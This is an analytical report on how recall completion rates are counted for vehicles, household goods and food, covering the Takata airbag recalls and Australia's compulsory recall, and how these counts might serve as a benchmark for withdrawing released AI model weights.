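# Consumer Product Recall Completion Rates as a Benchmark for Withdrawing AI Models

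## What is a recall completion rate, and what does it count?

A product recall is an organised effort to get back, repair, destroy or disable a product already supplied to users, usually because it is dangerous or breaks a safety rule. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of household goods such as toys, dressers and heaters, and the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, oversees recalls of meat, poultry and egg products.

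All three agencies keep some record of how much of a recalled product the maker has dealt with. For vehicles, the usual figure is the completion rate, the share of recalled units that the maker reports as remedied, after certain deductions from the total. Such figures measure how far a maker can undo a release, so they are a natural candidate for a benchmark for withdrawing AI models. How useful they are for this depends on what they count, which differs among the three agencies.

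### From defect to closed case

A vehicle recall starts when the manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or fails a federal standard. The manufacturer then files a defect report with NHTSA, which identifies the vehicles, describes the problem and sets out the plan for a free remedy. The manufacturer must write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of that filing, according to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). If the repair is not ready, owners get an interim letter first and a second one when it is. The manufacturer reports how many vehicles have been repaired so far every quarter for eight quarters, and then once a year for three more years.

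Recalls of household goods follow a similar course but involve more negotiation. Nearly all CPSC recalls are voluntary, so agency staff and the firm work out a "corrective action plan" together. In *Recall Effectiveness Workshop (Early Session)*, the agency's record of a 2017 meeting, the CPSC official Blake Rose listed what staff usually ask for: an immediate stop to sales, direct notice to distributors, shops and known buyers, a public announcement, and a refund, replacement or repair at no cost to the owner. Firms should also destroy the faulty units they take back so that nobody resells them.

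The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the later stages of a recall in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020). The firm files a progress report every month. For each "effectiveness check", CPSC staff visit a shop or distributor, call or email a customer, or look online. CPSC closes the case once it determines that the firm has adequately carried out its plan. A firm can do everything it promised while most of the units remain in people's homes, so a closed case doesn't prove that the completion rate was high.

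Stopping sales is only the first step in a recall. On its own it is a withdrawal, which ends further supply. If a shop clears its shelves of a faulty cot, the cots already in bedrooms stay there until a recall reaches their owners. Food regulators define these terms somewhat differently. FSIS's *Managing Adulterated or Misbranded Meat, Poultry, and Egg Products* defines "market withdrawal" as a firm's removal of product from commerce for a minor reason, such as discolouration, and "stock recovery" as its retrieval of product that never left its control. FSIS reserves "recall" for adulterated or misbranded product that is still on sale or on its way to buyers. When the only remaining packets are in home freezers, the agency considers a public health alert instead.

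### The vehicle formula

NHTSA calculates the completion rate of a single recall as follows:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

The vehicles counted as "remedied" include those that a mechanic inspected and found to need no repair, and those returned to inventory. Deductions from the denominator, such as scrapped or exported vehicles, raise the rate, sometimes substantially. In a hypothetical recall of 10,000 cars, suppose owners have scrapped or exported 1,000 and dealers have repaired 6,300. The rate is 70% (6,300 of 9,000), compared with 63% (6,300 of 10,000) without the deduction.

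Deducting a scrapped car is reasonable, since nobody will drive it again. Deducting an exported car is harder to justify, because it still has the defect. Manufacturers also report how many owners they could not reach, for example because the recall letter was returned. If those owners' cars count as unavailable, the total excludes some cars that are still on the road.

The completion rate also depends on when it is counted, because owners go on bringing cars in for years and some manufacturers keep reporting well beyond the period the rules require. To make recalls comparable, NHTSA uses the figure from the fifth quarterly report after the remedy became available, or an earlier one if the recall had already reached 100%. By that measure, the recalls that major manufacturers issued from 2018 to 2022 had a combined completion rate of 62.1%.

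The combined completion rate for several recalls depends on the averaging method. NHTSA gives the example of two Fiat Chrysler recalls from 2020, one of roughly 700 vehicles that reached 100% and one of roughly 3,000 that reached 86%. Pooling the vehicles gives a weighted average of 89% (3,280 remedied out of 3,700), in which the larger recall counts for more. Averaging the two percentages directly gives 93%, because both recalls then count equally despite their different sizes.

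The four-point gap comes entirely from the method of calculation. NHTSA prefers the weighted rate because recalls vary so widely in size. The weighted rate shows what share of all recalled vehicles the manufacturers fixed. The unweighted rate shows how the typical campaign went, so many small, easy recalls can raise it, while a very large recall that fails barely lowers it.

### Household goods and food

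CPSC's correction rate is the number of units refunded, replaced or repaired, divided by the number recalled. The formula, as GAO gives it, does not deduct units that owners have scrapped or lost. The rate also combines units held by manufacturers, distributors, retailers and consumers. An older CPSC form, the *Monthly Progress Report for Corrective Action Plan & Incident Update*, listed these four groups in separate rows above a total, and the overall correction rate corresponds to that total.

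Unsold stock is easy to recover because the firm knows which warehouses and shops hold it, and retailers can block its sale at the till. Buyers are much harder to find and persuade. An invented example shows how the two groups combine. Suppose a firm has made 10,000 faulty heaters. It could discover the fault early, after selling 4,000, or late, after selling 9,000. In either case, it recovers all the unsold heaters, and 6% of buyers respond.

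| | Early recall | Late recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unsold stock corrected | 6,000 of 6,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Buyers' heaters corrected | 240 of 4,000 | 540 of 9,000 |
| Consumer-level rate | 6% | 6% |
| Overall correction rate | 62% | 15% |
| Faulty heaters left with buyers | 3,760 | 8,460 |

The early recall has a respectable overall rate of 62%, even though 94 of every 100 heaters that buyers hold go uncorrected. Buyers behave identically in the later recall, but its overall rate is only 15% because less of the stock was still unsold when it began. Acting early does help, since fewer heaters reach homes. But the overall rate is a poor guide to what happens after a product leaves the maker's control. Measuring that requires the consumer-level rate, which is the correction rate among units that buyers already hold.

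CPSC's actual figures follow a similar pattern. Its compliance official Carol Cave presented data at the 2017 workshop showing a rate of about 65% across all levels and about 6% among consumers. The two rates are easy to confuse. *Measuring and maximising the impact of product recalls globally* (Gupta, 2018), a summary of an OECD workshop, describes the 65% as a "high average return rate" for the United States, which many readers would take to mean returns by consumers.

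Food recalls are usually measured by quantity, commonly weight. The recovery rate is the quantity recovered divided by the quantity recalled, and it can be low simply because people have already eaten the food. When an FSIS recall officer asks to close a case, the closing memo includes the amount recovered, if any. But the agency judges success by contacting a sample of the businesses that received the product and counting how many still have it available to the public.

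For a recall in the most serious class that involves 1,000 such businesses and no reported illness, staff check 80 of them and deem the recall ineffective if more than one still offers the product. If people have fallen ill, or if the food went to schools, staff check 200 and deem it ineffective if even one fails. This test measures whether dangerous product remains on sale, whereas the vehicle and household rates count product that the maker has dealt with. The test does not cover food in private kitchens.

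### What the rates leave out

The correction rate can be too low because it counts units as uncorrected even when they are no longer in use. GAO gives the example of a toy from a fast-food meal. An owner who hears of the recall will probably throw the toy away rather than send it back for a replacement. This removes the hazard, but the toy still counts as uncorrected. So do goods that wore out long before the recall. Most jurisdictions measure against the number of units supplied, which Gupta notes can mislead when the firm sold the product years earlier and few units remain in use.

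Other owners keep the product and change how they use it, or hear the warning and accept the risk. At the CPSC workshop, Cave acknowledged that the agency does not know how many people do so. The lawyer Chuck Samuels told CPSC that it was using "the wrong metric". He argued that it should estimate how many units are still in use and how many of those hazards have gone, allowing for product life, disposal, home repairs and changed behaviour. He conceded that this would not be an exact science. That is a serious weakness, because a firm that wanted to look successful could overestimate how many of its products people had thrown away.

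Repairs, by contrast, can make the completion rate too high. When the remedy is a kit that owners install themselves, CPSC knows how many people requested the kit but not how many installed it, so unused kits are counted as corrections. Nancy Cowles of the campaign group Kids in Danger suspected a further upward bias in the workshop data because it covered only closed cases, and recalls with a very poor response probably stay open longer. Cave answered that those cases would eventually close and enter later counts, but she accepted that the ones still open might be the troubled ones.

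The figures come from the firms themselves. NHTSA states that it cannot verify how many vehicles manufacturers report as remedied, exported, stolen or scrapped. A manufacturer that overstated its scrapped vehicles would raise its completion rate without repairing any more cars, and the agency's data would not show it. NHTSA also receives only one total per recall. If a recall covers two model years, the agency cannot tell whether owners of the older cars responded less, or even how many older cars there were.

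CPSC makes too few checks of its own to fill such a gap for household goods. GAO found an average of 8.57 effectiveness checks per recall among product-defect cases closed between January 2016 and May 2020. CPSC made no checks in one recall of more than 317,000 units with 27 reported injuries. In January 2021, the agency issued guidance that ties the number of checks to the size and risk of the recall.

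### One metric and missing reports

When GAO examined CPSC in 2020, the correction rate was the agency's only performance measure for recall effectiveness, but CPSC's own idea of effectiveness is broader. According to its page *Recall Effectiveness*, a recall should reduce the hazard, tell consumers about it and encourage them to act. GAO argued that a single figure could not measure all three, and suggested adding measures such as the number of buyers the firm contacted directly.

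The auditors also found gaps in the data behind the one figure CPSC had. Among product-defect recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020, only about 61% of firms had filed more than 75% of their monthly progress reports, and 25% had filed fewer than half. In one case CPSC received a single report covering about ten months. Agency officials said that firms that skipped several months usually gave up-to-date totals in their next report. If so, the final rates may be accurate, but staff could not spot a failing recall in time to correct it.

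CPSC has since acted on the criticism, and GAO lists all five of its recommendations as implemented. Since April 2022 the agency has tracked late and missing reports across all recalls. It had more difficulty finding a second measure. One candidate was the number of injuries after a recall. At the 2017 workshop, a representative of the retailer Target said her company counts a recall as effective if no more incidents follow. Cowles objected that some recalls begin before anyone has been hurt, and that a child can die five or ten years after the announcement. In 2022 CPSC compiled the injuries and deaths that firms had reported after recalls, but concluded that the data could not support a new measure because they did not necessarily show whether the recalled hazard was the cause. It turned instead to visits to the firm's recall webpage divided by the number of units recalled, which measures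 awareness but not whether the product has been removed from use.

### When nobody knows the total

A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a contracted provider controls. Users reach it over a network and never hold the file, so they lose access if the developer ends the service. An open-weight model has weights that people can download and run on their own machines without the developer. If the developer deletes the file from a public platform, new downloads from that page stop, but copies already downloaded still work.

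The rates for cars, heaters and meat have a known denominator, based on the number of units or pounds the maker built or shipped, and the arguments are about what to subtract. Nobody knows the denominator for freely copied model weights. Anyone who has the file can make another copy at almost no cost and without telling the developer, so the total can grow during the recall. A count of downloads doesn't give the total, because one person may download the same file five times while another copies a single download to a thousand machines. A developer might confirm 50,000 deletions and be unable to tell whether that was 90% of the copies or 1%.

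## What share of recalled vehicles gets repaired?

About four in ten recalled vehicles are still unrepaired more than a year after the repair becomes available, although makers can trace vehicles better than almost any other consumer product. Every car has a unique vehicle identification number, which state motor vehicle departments link to an owner. The maker must write to that owner, and franchised dealers do the repair for free. According to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), federal law also bars the sale of a new car with an open recall. Vehicle recalls are therefore a reasonable upper reference for products whose holders are harder to find.

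### Six in ten by the fifth quarter

The fullest count, a January 2025 study by NHTSA, covers 3,297 recalls of cars, SUVs, minivans and light trucks that began between 2010 and 2022. These recalls involved 336,077,985 vehicles, counting a vehicle once for each time it was recalled. By the fifth quarter, the major manufacturers had remedied 61% of the vehicles they recalled. The annual rate ranged from 52% for recalls from 2015 to 69% for those from 2022.

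Measuring completion at the fifth quarterly report compares recalls after the same amount of time, and nearly every recall has a fifth report because even the older rules required six. Most of the repairs that will happen have usually happened by then. One small example is Toyota's 2025 recall of 1,716 vehicles because the driver's airbag might not deploy. According to the company's quarterly totals, published by NHTSA (2026), Toyota had repaired 38% of the vehicles by the first report, 64% by the second, 73% by the third and 79% by the fifth. The sixth report added only two points. Toyota also listed 135 vehicles as unreachable, and removing them from the total would raise the fifth-quarter rate from 79% to 86%.

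NHTSA's 2026 report gives a weighted average completion rate of 65.8% for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. This is almost five points higher than the 61% in the earlier study, but the difference isn't evidence that owners have become more responsive. The newer figure covers all vehicle recalls rather than those of the major light-vehicle makers, and it leaves out 2010 and 2011. It may also include repairs made after the fifth quarter, because NHTSA describes it as the average for recalls with at least five quarters of reports.

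### Old cars and late repairs

Vehicle age has a large effect on completion rates. NHTSA found a rate of 84.1% for recalls from 2018 to 2022 in which the oldest vehicle was no more than three years old. The study's summary table gives 34.2% for ages four to nine and 62.6% for ten or more. Taken literally, these figures mean that very old cars are repaired far more often than middle-aged ones, which contradicts the study's own text.

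Two rows in the summary table look swapped, and the appendix shows that they can't be right as printed. For recalls from 2022, vehicles aged four to nine are from model years 2013 to 2018. The appendix gives a completion rate above 37% for every one of those model years, so their average cannot be the 31.4% in the table. If the rows are swapped, completion falls from 84% to 63% and then to 34% as vehicles age.

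NHTSA's earlier *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2021) gives the example of Toyota Camrys recalled in 2013. The completion rate was 88% for cars from the 2013 model year and 37% for those from the 2003 model year.

Newer cars are more likely to get recall repairs because they go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, and a mechanic can do the repair on the same visit. The dealer also knows the buyer and has a reason to stay in touch. Older cars have often had several owners, who take them to an independent garage or don't have them serviced at all.

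Owner records also become less accurate as cars age. Manufacturers buy owner data from companies that merge state records with other sources, and the software may have to choose between two addresses for the same person. NHTSA reports that in older campaigns, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address every year. One manufacturer found that around 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. In a pilot that sent canvassers to people's homes, nearly half of the owner records were wrong, mostly because the owner had sold the car or moved.

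Completion rates are also lower when the remedy is delayed. In the 2025 study, recalls whose makers offered a remedy within 60 days of reporting the defect reached roughly 80%, compared with roughly 50% when the remedy took a year. The five quarters start when the remedy becomes available, so owners in the slow recalls had just as long to respond. NHTSA suggests that people who ask for a repair and can't get one become frustrated or lose interest. It has no data on whether a phased launch, in which some owners get the repair before others, lowers completion rates as much as having no repair available at all.

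### Predicting the completion rate

NHTSA built a statistical model to identify recalls with lower completion rates than their circumstances would suggest. The agency started with 13 candidate factors, including the faulty component, the number of vehicles and whether the description of the risk contained words such as "fire" or "death". It then used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to rank the factors by how much they helped predict the completion rate. The top three were the age of the oldest vehicle, the manufacturer, and the time between the defect report and the remedy.

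The agency then trained several kinds of model on those three factors and compared them by cross-validation, splitting the recalls into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, in rotation. The most accurate was gradient boosting, in which each new decision tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees. NHTSA turned the model into a lookup table with 3,024 combinations of the three factors. When a recall's completion rate falls far below the rate in the table, staff have a reason to ask the manufacturer why.

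The predictions are useful but rough. They came within 10 percentage points of the actual rate for about 61% of recalls, and for 65% of those by the major manufacturers. The 61% matches the overall completion rate only by coincidence. NHTSA built the model from these same recalls, so it may do worse on new ones.

Newer cars also go unrepaired more often than the averages suggest. Of the 2,515 recalls involving vehicles no more than four years old, 552 had completion rates below 75%.

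The model shows associations, so the three factors are not necessarily causes. Recalls were not randomly assigned to early or late remedies. If parts take longest to arrive for old cars, some of the 30-point gap between prompt and late remedies is an effect of age. NHTSA also has no data on owners' incomes, where they live or how dangerous they think the defect is. The measure of age is crude too, because a recall of 100,000 vehicles counts as old if just one vehicle is old.

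The manufacturer's effect is the hardest to interpret. Mercedes-Benz's completion rate was 24.5% for its 2019 recalls and 90.3% for its 2020 recalls. A company's relationship with its customers doesn't change that much in a year, so the difference probably comes from what it recalled. In its more recent list of individual recalls, NHTSA warns against comparing rates across recalls or manufacturers, partly because of parts shortages.

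### The Takata airbags

The largest vehicle recall in US history involved old cars and late repairs. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators whose propellant can degrade after years of heat and humidity. In a crash, a degraded inflator may burst and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. The US recalls began in 2008 and grew to about 67 million airbags from 19 vehicle manufacturers. NHTSA has confirmed 28 US deaths from the inflators.

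Some of the cars in the Takata airbag recalls were up to 20 years old, and there were far too few replacement parts. By the fifth quarter, Mercedes-Benz had completed 12.2% of its Takata repairs, compared with 70.2% for its other recalls. Subaru's completion rate for all its 2015 recalls was 29.0%, but 85.1% when the Takata recalls are excluded. Recalls this large also lowered the industry's averages. However, Honda's Takata rate was not far below the rate for its other recalls, so a low rate was not inevitable.

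Progress was slow at first. Insurance Journal (2014) reported in November that, by Bloomberg News's calculation, manufacturers had fixed about 6% of almost 8 million recalled cars. A year later, NHTSA set up a Coordinated Remedy Program. It grouped vehicles by risk, based on their age and exposure to heat and humidity, and directed scarce parts to the most dangerous ones first. An independent monitor, the former prosecutor John Buretta, advised the manufacturers and tracked their progress.

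This didn't produce quick results either. In September 2017, 20 million of the 31.5 million vehicles then under recall, or 64%, still had defective inflators, according to the monitor's figures in Insurance Journal (2017). The repair rate rose slowly partly because the recall kept expanding, adding millions of unrepaired cars each time. But manufacturers were also behind on the most urgent cases. NHTSA had told 12 of them to repair every vehicle in the top three risk groups by the end of 2017, and none did. Beene reported in *US Regulators Slam Low Takata Air Bag Recall Rate by Carmakers* that they had left more than 7 million of nearly 20 million priority inflators in place.

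Repair rates rose sharply for some of the most dangerous vehicles. Ford had told owners of certain 2006 Ranger trucks not to drive them, and NHTSA reported that the repair rate for these trucks rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% in October. Honda's high-risk cars from model years 2001 to 2003 reached 96%. Cars of that age normally have low repair rates, so a very determined campaign can overcome the effect of age.

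Manufacturers and officials tried many ways to get more vehicles repaired in this period, including home visits by mechanics, free towing by dealers, and door-to-door canvassing. In 2019, several state motor vehicle departments sent letters under their own logo to about 4.6 million owners, after which repair rates in some states rose by more than 300%. Many of these efforts overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. NHTSA acknowledges that there is no body of peer-reviewed research on which messages get owners to act.

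By January 2020, manufacturers had replaced 36 million of the roughly 56 million airbags under recall, and about 15.9 million still needed replacing, according to Axios (2020). The other 4 million or so may have been in cars that manufacturers had written off as scrapped or exported. The unrepaired cars still on the road tended to be older and to have changed owners.

### How close to finished is the US recall?

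Two figures from February 2026 imply very different repair rates for vehicles with Takata airbags. Samilton (2026), in *New Stellantis "do not drive" recall makes clear Takata air bags are still a danger*, reported NHTSA's statement that manufacturers had repaired about 98% of them. The vehicle-history company CARFAX announced that more than 5 million vehicles in the United States still had defective Takata airbags, but its press release, *225,000 More Vehicles Receive "Do Not Drive" Warning for Takata Airbags*, does not explain how it arrived at that number.

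The two figures can't be measuring the same thing. If each of the 67 million airbags had been in a separate car, 5 million cars would be more than 7% of the total, and the true share would be higher because many cars had two of them. The most likely explanation is that NHTSA's percentage leaves out vehicles that manufacturers class as unreachable, while CARFAX's count includes some that nobody drives any more.

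The deduction could be large. In its 2026 report, NHTSA says that manufacturers classed up to 30% of vehicles in the Takata recalls as unreachable. At the extreme, a manufacturer that deducted 30% of its recalled vehicles and repaired 98% of the rest would have repaired only 69% of the total. Some of the deductions are also mistakes. State rules on scrapping and titles differ, and one industry participant found that as many as half of the vehicles in transit were wrongly labeled unreachable. So the 98% is best read as the repair rate among vehicles that manufacturers could still find, and an unknown number of the others may still be on the road.

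Stellantis, the parent company of Chrysler and Jeep, said it had completed about 95% of its Takata repairs, according to WSOC-TV's *Chrysler, Dodge parent company Stellantis issues 'do not drive' notice for 225K vehicles*. In February 2026, it told the owners of the remaining 225,000 vehicles to stop driving them.

The Takata recall grew again in November 2026, when Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.12 million more US vehicles with Takata inflators that contain a drying agent. Honda planned to start sending interim letters on 18 December, according to Potter's *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk*. Toyota expected to have replacement inflators by early 2027, according to The Business Times' *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk*. Some owners will therefore hear about the danger before a repair is available, a situation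 associated with low completion rates.

### Australia's 99.9%

Australia used much stronger powers against the same defect. Its government ordered a compulsory recall on 27 February 2018, after an investigation by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). Suppliers had to account for every affected vehicle by 31 December 2020. In March 2021, the ACCC announced that suppliers had accounted for 99.9% of 3.06 million vehicles.

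Suppliers could account for a vehicle without repairing it. The ACCC "deemed" about 312,000 of these vehicles complete even though they still had their original airbags. Of these, 118,020 had been written off or stolen, 94,927 had been off the register for more than two years, 40,741 had owners whom suppliers could not contact, and 58,198 had owners who did not respond. Suppliers had actually replaced the airbags in about 2.75 million vehicles, or 90% of the total.

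The rate depends heavily on which of these groups the total excludes. The table shows the rate calculated from the ACCC's numbers, with one more group removed from the total in each row.

| Vehicles left out of the total | Total remaining | Share with airbags replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 million | 90% |
| Written off or stolen | 2.94 million | 93% |
| Also unregistered for over two years | 2.85 million | 96% |
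| Also owner not found or not responding | 2.75 million | 99.9% |

A stolen car, unlike a scrapped one, may still be in use. An unregistered car could also return to the road, although the ACCC was working with the states to prevent re-registration without proof of repair. The last row is the hardest to justify because it removes almost 99,000 cars whose owners did not respond to the recall, and a completion rate should measure that failure. The ACCC responded that many of these cars were no longer on the road and that registration checks would catch the rest.

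These deemed cases also explain part of the progress in the final year. At the end of 2019, ACCC figures showed 2.59 million vehicles repaired and 256,000 outstanding. By March 2021, fewer than 2,000 were outstanding, but the number repaired had risen by only about 155,000. Most of the other 100,000 or so vehicles must have left the outstanding count because the ACCC deemed them complete.

Even with nothing deducted, the Australian rate of 90% is well above the typical US rate of 61%, which is already raised by deductions. The comparison is inexact because the Australian recall had nearly three years from the compulsory order, while the US figure stops at the fifth quarter. But the Australian rate is probably the best guide to what a regulator can achieve when it has legal authority and knows where almost every unit is.

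To get there, suppliers had to contact owners who hadn't responded repeatedly and through different channels, and they replaced an average of 3,100 airbags a day, according to CarExpert. ACCC staff travelled to remote communities, including the Tiwi Islands and Palm Island. States and territories also imposed registration sanctions on cars with unrepaired airbags, so owners who ignored the letters risked losing the legal right to drive them. Suppliers still had to replace the remaining airbags after the deadline.

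### Making repair a condition of registration

NHTSA credits Australia's result to the registration ban and cites the 99.9% figure without mentioning the deemed vehicles. The ban very likely helped, because it gave owners a stronger reason to act than a letter could. But Australia combined it with a compulsory order and intensive outreach, so its separate effect is unknown. Germany also withdraws the registration of cars whose owners ignore a recall, and California refuses to renew the registration of cars with unresolved emissions recalls.

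NHTSA has no power to make owners repair their cars. It has reservations about making repairs a condition of registration, because older cars more often belong to people with low incomes, who may have no other way of getting to work. For now, it prefers to have states tell owners about open recalls when they register their cars. Four states, Maryland, California, Texas and Ohio, received grants to do this. They sent notices covering 9.5 million open recalls, and owners had nearly 2 million of the repairs done during the programmes, or about 21%. Some of those owners would presumably have had the repairs done without a notice.

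In December 2026, Eric Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for people injured by Takata airbags, wrote to officials in 56 US states and territories. He asked them to require the Takata repair before they renew a car's registration, pass the car at inspection or transfer it to a new owner. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) identified no state or territory that had adopted the proposal.

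## What share of recalled household goods do consumers return or fix?

The consumer-level rate for household goods in CPSC's 2017 data was only about 6%, though it was around 15% to 20% for cribs and strollers and about 50% where the firm could contact nearly every buyer. Most household goods have no equivalent of the vehicle register, so the maker of a toaster may never learn who bought it. Household recalls are therefore a closer comparison than vehicle recalls for any product whose holders are unknown.

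### The 865 cases

CPSC's analysts used 865 closed cases in which a firm had agreed to a corrective action plan for a defective product. Carol Cave told the workshop that the cases came from fiscal years 2013 to 2016, but the agency's later summary, *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018), dates them to 2014 to 2016. Cave's dates are probably right, because one of the recalls she discussed was from 2013.

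In recalls from 2016, manufacturers corrected only around 90% of the units they still held. Cave attributed the gap to theft, shops losing track of goods, and firms not always updating the stock figures they first gave the agency.

CPSC's 6% figure excludes recalls of products that broke a specific federal rule, such as the flammability standard for children's sleepwear. This omission matters more now than it did in 2017. Such recalls made up about 14% of the total between 2016 and 2020. In 2025, they made up nearly half, or 208 of the 422 recalls CPSC announced, according to *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (Mays, 2026).

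### Price, remedy and risk

Owners responded more often when the product was expensive. In CPSC's data, the consumer-level rate was 4% for goods under $20 and about 32% for goods at $10,000 or more. The rate rose steadily with price, except that it was only 15% for goods between $1,000 and $4,999. A single 2013 recall, with about 1.6 million units in buyers' hands, lowered that figure. Excluding that recall, the rate was about 33%.

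The size of that drop also shows that CPSC must have pooled the units across recalls, as NHTSA does for its weighted rate. With every recall counted equally, the average would still have been about 16.5% even if the group had contained only one other recall and nobody had responded to the bad one. If CPSC calculated the 6% in the same way, many smaller recalls may have had higher rates.

British research found a similar effect of price. A 2000 study for the Department of Trade and Industry concluded that recalls of items under £10, then about $15, usually recovered less than 10% of them. The rate for more expensive items was 44% to 51%, according to CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012). That is higher than the rate for any price group Cave mentioned. However, CPSC's summary does not show whether the British figures include unsold stock, which would raise them, so they are better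 evidence for the effect of price than for a difference between the two countries.

Price may also be a proxy for other factors. Expensive goods tend to last longer, so more of them are still in use at the time of the recall. Firms are more likely to have a delivery address or warranty record for a costly purchase.

The results by remedy are more tentative. Firms offered a refund, a repair, a replacement or some combination of these in 98% of cases. Cave said consumers seemed to respond to having a choice. She thought the response to repairs might mean people wanted to keep what they had bought, but she wanted to check this part of the data for outliers before relying on it.

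Parents and caregivers rated a recall worse and were less likely to tell other people about it when the firm offered only a repair, according to a survey in Kids In Danger's *New KID Report and Consumer Survey Reveal Need for Improvements* (2024). They most often gave safety as their reason for taking part in a recall, and time and effort as their reasons for not doing so.

Surprisingly, CPSC found that products its staff rated as more hazardous had lower correction rates than those rated as having a low hazard or none. The rates were lower at every level, including among manufacturers and shops, and owners' indifference to serious risks can't explain why manufacturers corrected less of their own stock.

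A more likely explanation is that the firms differed. The low-hazard group consisted of "Fast Track" cases, in which a firm asks CPSC for a recall. In the other group, CPSC staff had made a preliminary finding that the product was dangerous. Firms that come forward may keep better records, act sooner or put more effort into the recall.

### Direct notice and press releases

The largest gap in the data is between two kinds of recall announcement, with a consumer-level rate of about 50% for recall alerts and 6% for press releases. CPSC normally issues a press release jointly with the firm. A firm can instead use a recall alert, which CPSC distributes less widely, if it shows that it can contact all or virtually all buyers directly and gives the agency a list of them.

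A toy maker might not be able to raise its rate from 6% to 50% just by getting its customers' addresses. Firms that qualify for a recall alert already know their buyers, and they often sell different kinds of product. Walt Sanders, a former CPSC employee, described a recall of cracked bicycle frames that cost $8,000 each. The company had a list of all 425 buyers and wrote to them. People who have spent that much on a bicycle would probably respond to a press release too, if they saw it.

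Two unusual recalls may account for a good part of the 50%. Both involved personal emergency transmitters, which people use to call for help. Each covered roughly 200,000 units, all already with users. The firms knew who the users were, and the users had a strong reason to respond because a faulty transmitter might not work in an emergency. Cave said the correction rates were extremely high. The two recalls helped give personal care products the highest consumer-level rate of any category, about 30%, even though the category also includes hair dryers and curling irons.

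CPSC probably classed both recalls as recall alerts, since the firms had direct contact details. Their effect on the 50% average depends on how many other units that group contained, which Cave did not say. In a hypothetical case where firms corrected 90% of the 400,000 transmitters, and recall alerts covered 800,000 units altogether, the other products would need a rate of only 10% to bring the average to 50%. If recall alerts covered 4 million units, the other products would need a rate of about 46%. The benefit of direct notice could therefore be much smaller than the reported gap, or nearly as large.

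The comparison could also understate the benefit of direct notice. CPSC asks firms in every recall to contact any buyers they know of, so some of the people who responded in the press-release group had probably received a letter or an email. A home shopping retailer that had its customers' contact details also reported a high response rate, telling CPSC in 2003 that 60% of them responded to its recalls. Even with direct notice, four or five out of every ten owners did not respond.

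Recalls that reach every buyer directly are also rare. The consumer-level rate for all recalls was about 6%, the same as for press releases alone. If CPSC calculated both rates by pooling units, recall alerts covered at most about 2% of the units in buyers' hands, because a larger share would have raised the combined rate noticeably above 6%.

### Cribs and strollers

An earlier CPSC study, published in 2012, covers in more detail how owners respond when firms can't contact most of them. It includes 32 recalls of cribs and strollers from fiscal years 2010 and 2011. Buyers had to contact the firm for a repair kit or, occasionally, a store credit or replacement. Firms had sold more than 13 million of these products, at an average price of $188.

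Many of the cribs and strollers were no longer in use by the time of the recall, so CPSC staff estimated how many still were. They assumed that a child uses a crib for 24 months and a stroller for 36, and used estimates that 37% of cribs and 27% of strollers are handed down or bought second-hand. They concluded that about 6.3 million of the 13 million were still in use.

On average, firms received inquiries equal to 18% of units sold, or about 25% of units still in use. The average correction rate was 15% of units sold, or 20% of units in use. Since the correction rate was not far below the inquiry rate, most owners of uncorrected products seem never to have contacted the firms, either because they hadn't heard of the recall or because they had and did nothing.

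The 25% is an unweighted average of the recalls' rates. Firms reported about 1.2 million inquiries in total, and dividing that total by all the units gives lower figures.

| Method | Share of units sold | Share of units in use |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the rates for each recall | 18% | 25% |
| All inquiries divided by all units | 9% | 19% |

Larger recalls must have had a weaker response, because the two rows would otherwise be closer together. Fewer than 1.2 million owners may also have made contact, since someone who telephoned and then emailed could be counted twice.

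Firms tried to notify only about 467,000 customers directly, equal to less than 4% of the number of units sold. Yet 15 firms that reported no direct notice received more than 450,000 inquiries in total, so public announcements reached some owners. Of the roughly 353,000 people who told the firm how they first heard about the recall, 44% named a website, 9% a letter and 8% a phone call. Only 13 firms supplied this information, and some of it was inconsistent. In some recalls, owners reported phone calls that the firm had no record of making.

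### Registration cards

Congress has tried to give makers of infant products the contact details they lack. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires makers of durable infant and toddler products, such as cribs, high chairs and strollers, to supply a registration card and a way to register online, so they can write to registered owners about a recall. Many of the cribs and strollers in CPSC's study were too old to be covered, because the recalls included an average of six years of sales.

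Starting in 1993, a similar NHTSA rule required child car seat manufacturers to include a postage-paid registration form with every new seat. The registration rate rose from 3% before the rule to an average of 27% between 1996 and 2000, according to NHTSA research that CPSC summarised in 2012. The repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%.

For every 100 seats, about 24 more owners registered after the rule, but only about eight more had a recalled seat repaired. The research compared the periods before and after the rule, so other changes during the 1990s may also have contributed. Nearly three-quarters of owners still didn't register, even with a postage-paid form in the box. Registration rates can be much lower without such a rule. A maker of self-assembly office furniture reported that about 9% of its original buyers used the warranty registration card.

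In *Comments of Public Citizen, Kids In Danger, Consumer Federation of America* (2018), six consumer groups argued that it was unrealistic to expect most people to mail in a registration card. They cited polling by the marketing firm Registria, in which 77% of respondents preferred paper registration in 2005 and 75% preferred digital registration in 2016. The groups wanted shops to register buyers automatically, or almost automatically, at purchase. They also objected that the legal registration requirement covers only infant and toddler products, which leaves out most of what CPSC recalls.

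Registration records also go out of date. The card identifies the first buyer, but many cribs later pass to another family. Families with young children move often. In the United States, 18% of children aged one to four changed address between 2010 and 2011.

### Children's products recalled in 2022

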